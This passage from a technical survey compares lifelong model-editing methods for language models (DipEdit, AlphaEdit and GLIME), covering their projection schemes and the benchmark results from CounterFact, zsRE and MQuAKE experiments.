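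Later edits can't use protected directions. *Relaxing the Constraints* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, ACL Findings 2026) argues that this becomes a serious problem when an editor adds the directions of each finished edit to the protected set and forbids any movement along them. As edits accumulate, the projection removes more of each new gradient, and the edits generalize less well.

Their editor, DipEdit, shrinks the movement along protected directions instead of forbidding it. It stores the directions in a matrix $M$ and gives each one an importance between 0 and 1, which form the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. The gradient $g$ then becomes

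$$g' = g - M\Lambda M^\top g$$

DipEdit ranks the directions by how strongly all the edits so far have used them, then gives each one an importance that sets how much of the gradient along it the projection removes. The term "dual importance" refers to these two scores, one for the ranking and one for the projection. The top share of directions get an importance of 1, which removes the gradient along them entirely, and the rest decline linearly to a minimum. With ten directions, a top share of 30% and a minimum of 0.3, the fifth direction would get $0.3 + 0.7\times\tfrac{5}{7} = 0.8$, so a fifth of the gradient along it would remain.

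To isolate the effect, Chen and colleagues ran strict and scaled projection in the same software with 2,000 CounterFact edits. They wrote the strict version themselves because the code for KDE, the editor it imitates, was not public.

| Model and projection | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, strict | 97.10% | 90.02% | 75.30% |
| Llama 3, scaled | 98.95% | 93.05% | 74.12% |
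| GPT-J, strict | 99.55% | 93.62% | 78.85% |
| GPT-J, scaled | 99.85% | 96.05% | 78.43% |

Scaling raises generalization by two or three points and lowers locality by about a point or less. This supports the objection, but the problem is small at 2,000 edits.

Chen and colleagues also compared DipEdit with AlphaEdit on longer sequences of edits, using GPT-2 XL. On CounterFact, DipEdit's lead in generalization grew from about two points after 5,000 edits (89.98% against 88.15%) to about eight after 10,000 (82.00% against 73.83%). AlphaEdit protects earlier edits with a penalty, not a strict projection, so strict protection of those edits can't explain the growing gap. A strict baseline at 10,000 edits would have been a better test.

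Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", looked for the point at which AlphaEdit breaks down. They confirmed its scores at 2,000 edits, then kept going on CounterFact:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
| GPT-J | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |

Choosing at random between the old and the new answer would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but GPT-J's recovery counts against this, since a full space shouldn't have room for 5,000 more edits. They leave open whether the recovery is real. The GPT-2 XL result also conflicts with that of Chen and colleagues, who measured 97.72% for AlphaEdit on the same model and dataset after 5,000 edits. A fault in one of the two setups seems more likely than a hard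 limit at 5,000 edits.

The best evidence for the objection may be CrispEdit's own results, where raising the threshold $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.99 with everything else fixed more than halved edit success on zsRE. In *AlphaEdit+*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues loosen the null-space constraint for another reason. They found that AlphaEdit has trouble when new facts conflict strongly with facts already stored in the model.

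### Projection combined with replay

GLIME, the editor from *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026), keeps strict projection and adds two other protections. It projects each gradient away from directions that earlier updates used, and discards the oldest directions when its store is full. This stops the protected set from growing, but the oldest edits lose their protection.

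Replay makes up for some of that loss. With each new edit, GLIME also trains on three randomly chosen earlier edits, at a tenth of the weight. The third part, preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the better of two responses to an unrelated question, so that it keeps writing normally.

The researchers tested every combination of the three parts on Llama 3.1 with sequential edits from MQuAKE-Remastered, a dataset built for questions that need several facts. They measured portability here with four-option multiple-choice questions.

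| Parts in use | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 12.0% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| Projection | 52.8% | 53.3% | 25.9% | 31.3% |
| Replay | 62.4% | 61.5% | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| Projection and replay | 82.6% | 74.5% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Replay and preferences | 80.0% | 78.6% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| All three | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 63.3% |

Projection alone more than tripled edit success, and adding replay raised it by another 30 points. With both, however, the model could barely answer multiple-choice questions. It scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it had stopped naming an option at all. Preference optimisation fixed this. When replay and preference optimisation were already in use, projection raised edit success by only three points but portability by 22.

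These scores count an answer as correct if it contains the right words anywhere. When a language model judged the answers instead, GLIME's edit success fell from 83.0% to 77.5%. Locality remained poor even with all three parts. GRACE, which doesn't change the model's weights, scored 71.4% on the same unrelated questions, so the model lost nearly half of its correct answers to them under GLIME.

In a longer test on zsRE, AlphaEdit's overall performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's stayed much steadier up to 5,000. GLIME takes about nine seconds per edit, or more than seven hours for 3,000 edits, and must store earlier edits for replay. Neither GLIME's tests nor DipEdit's main comparisons included SERAC.
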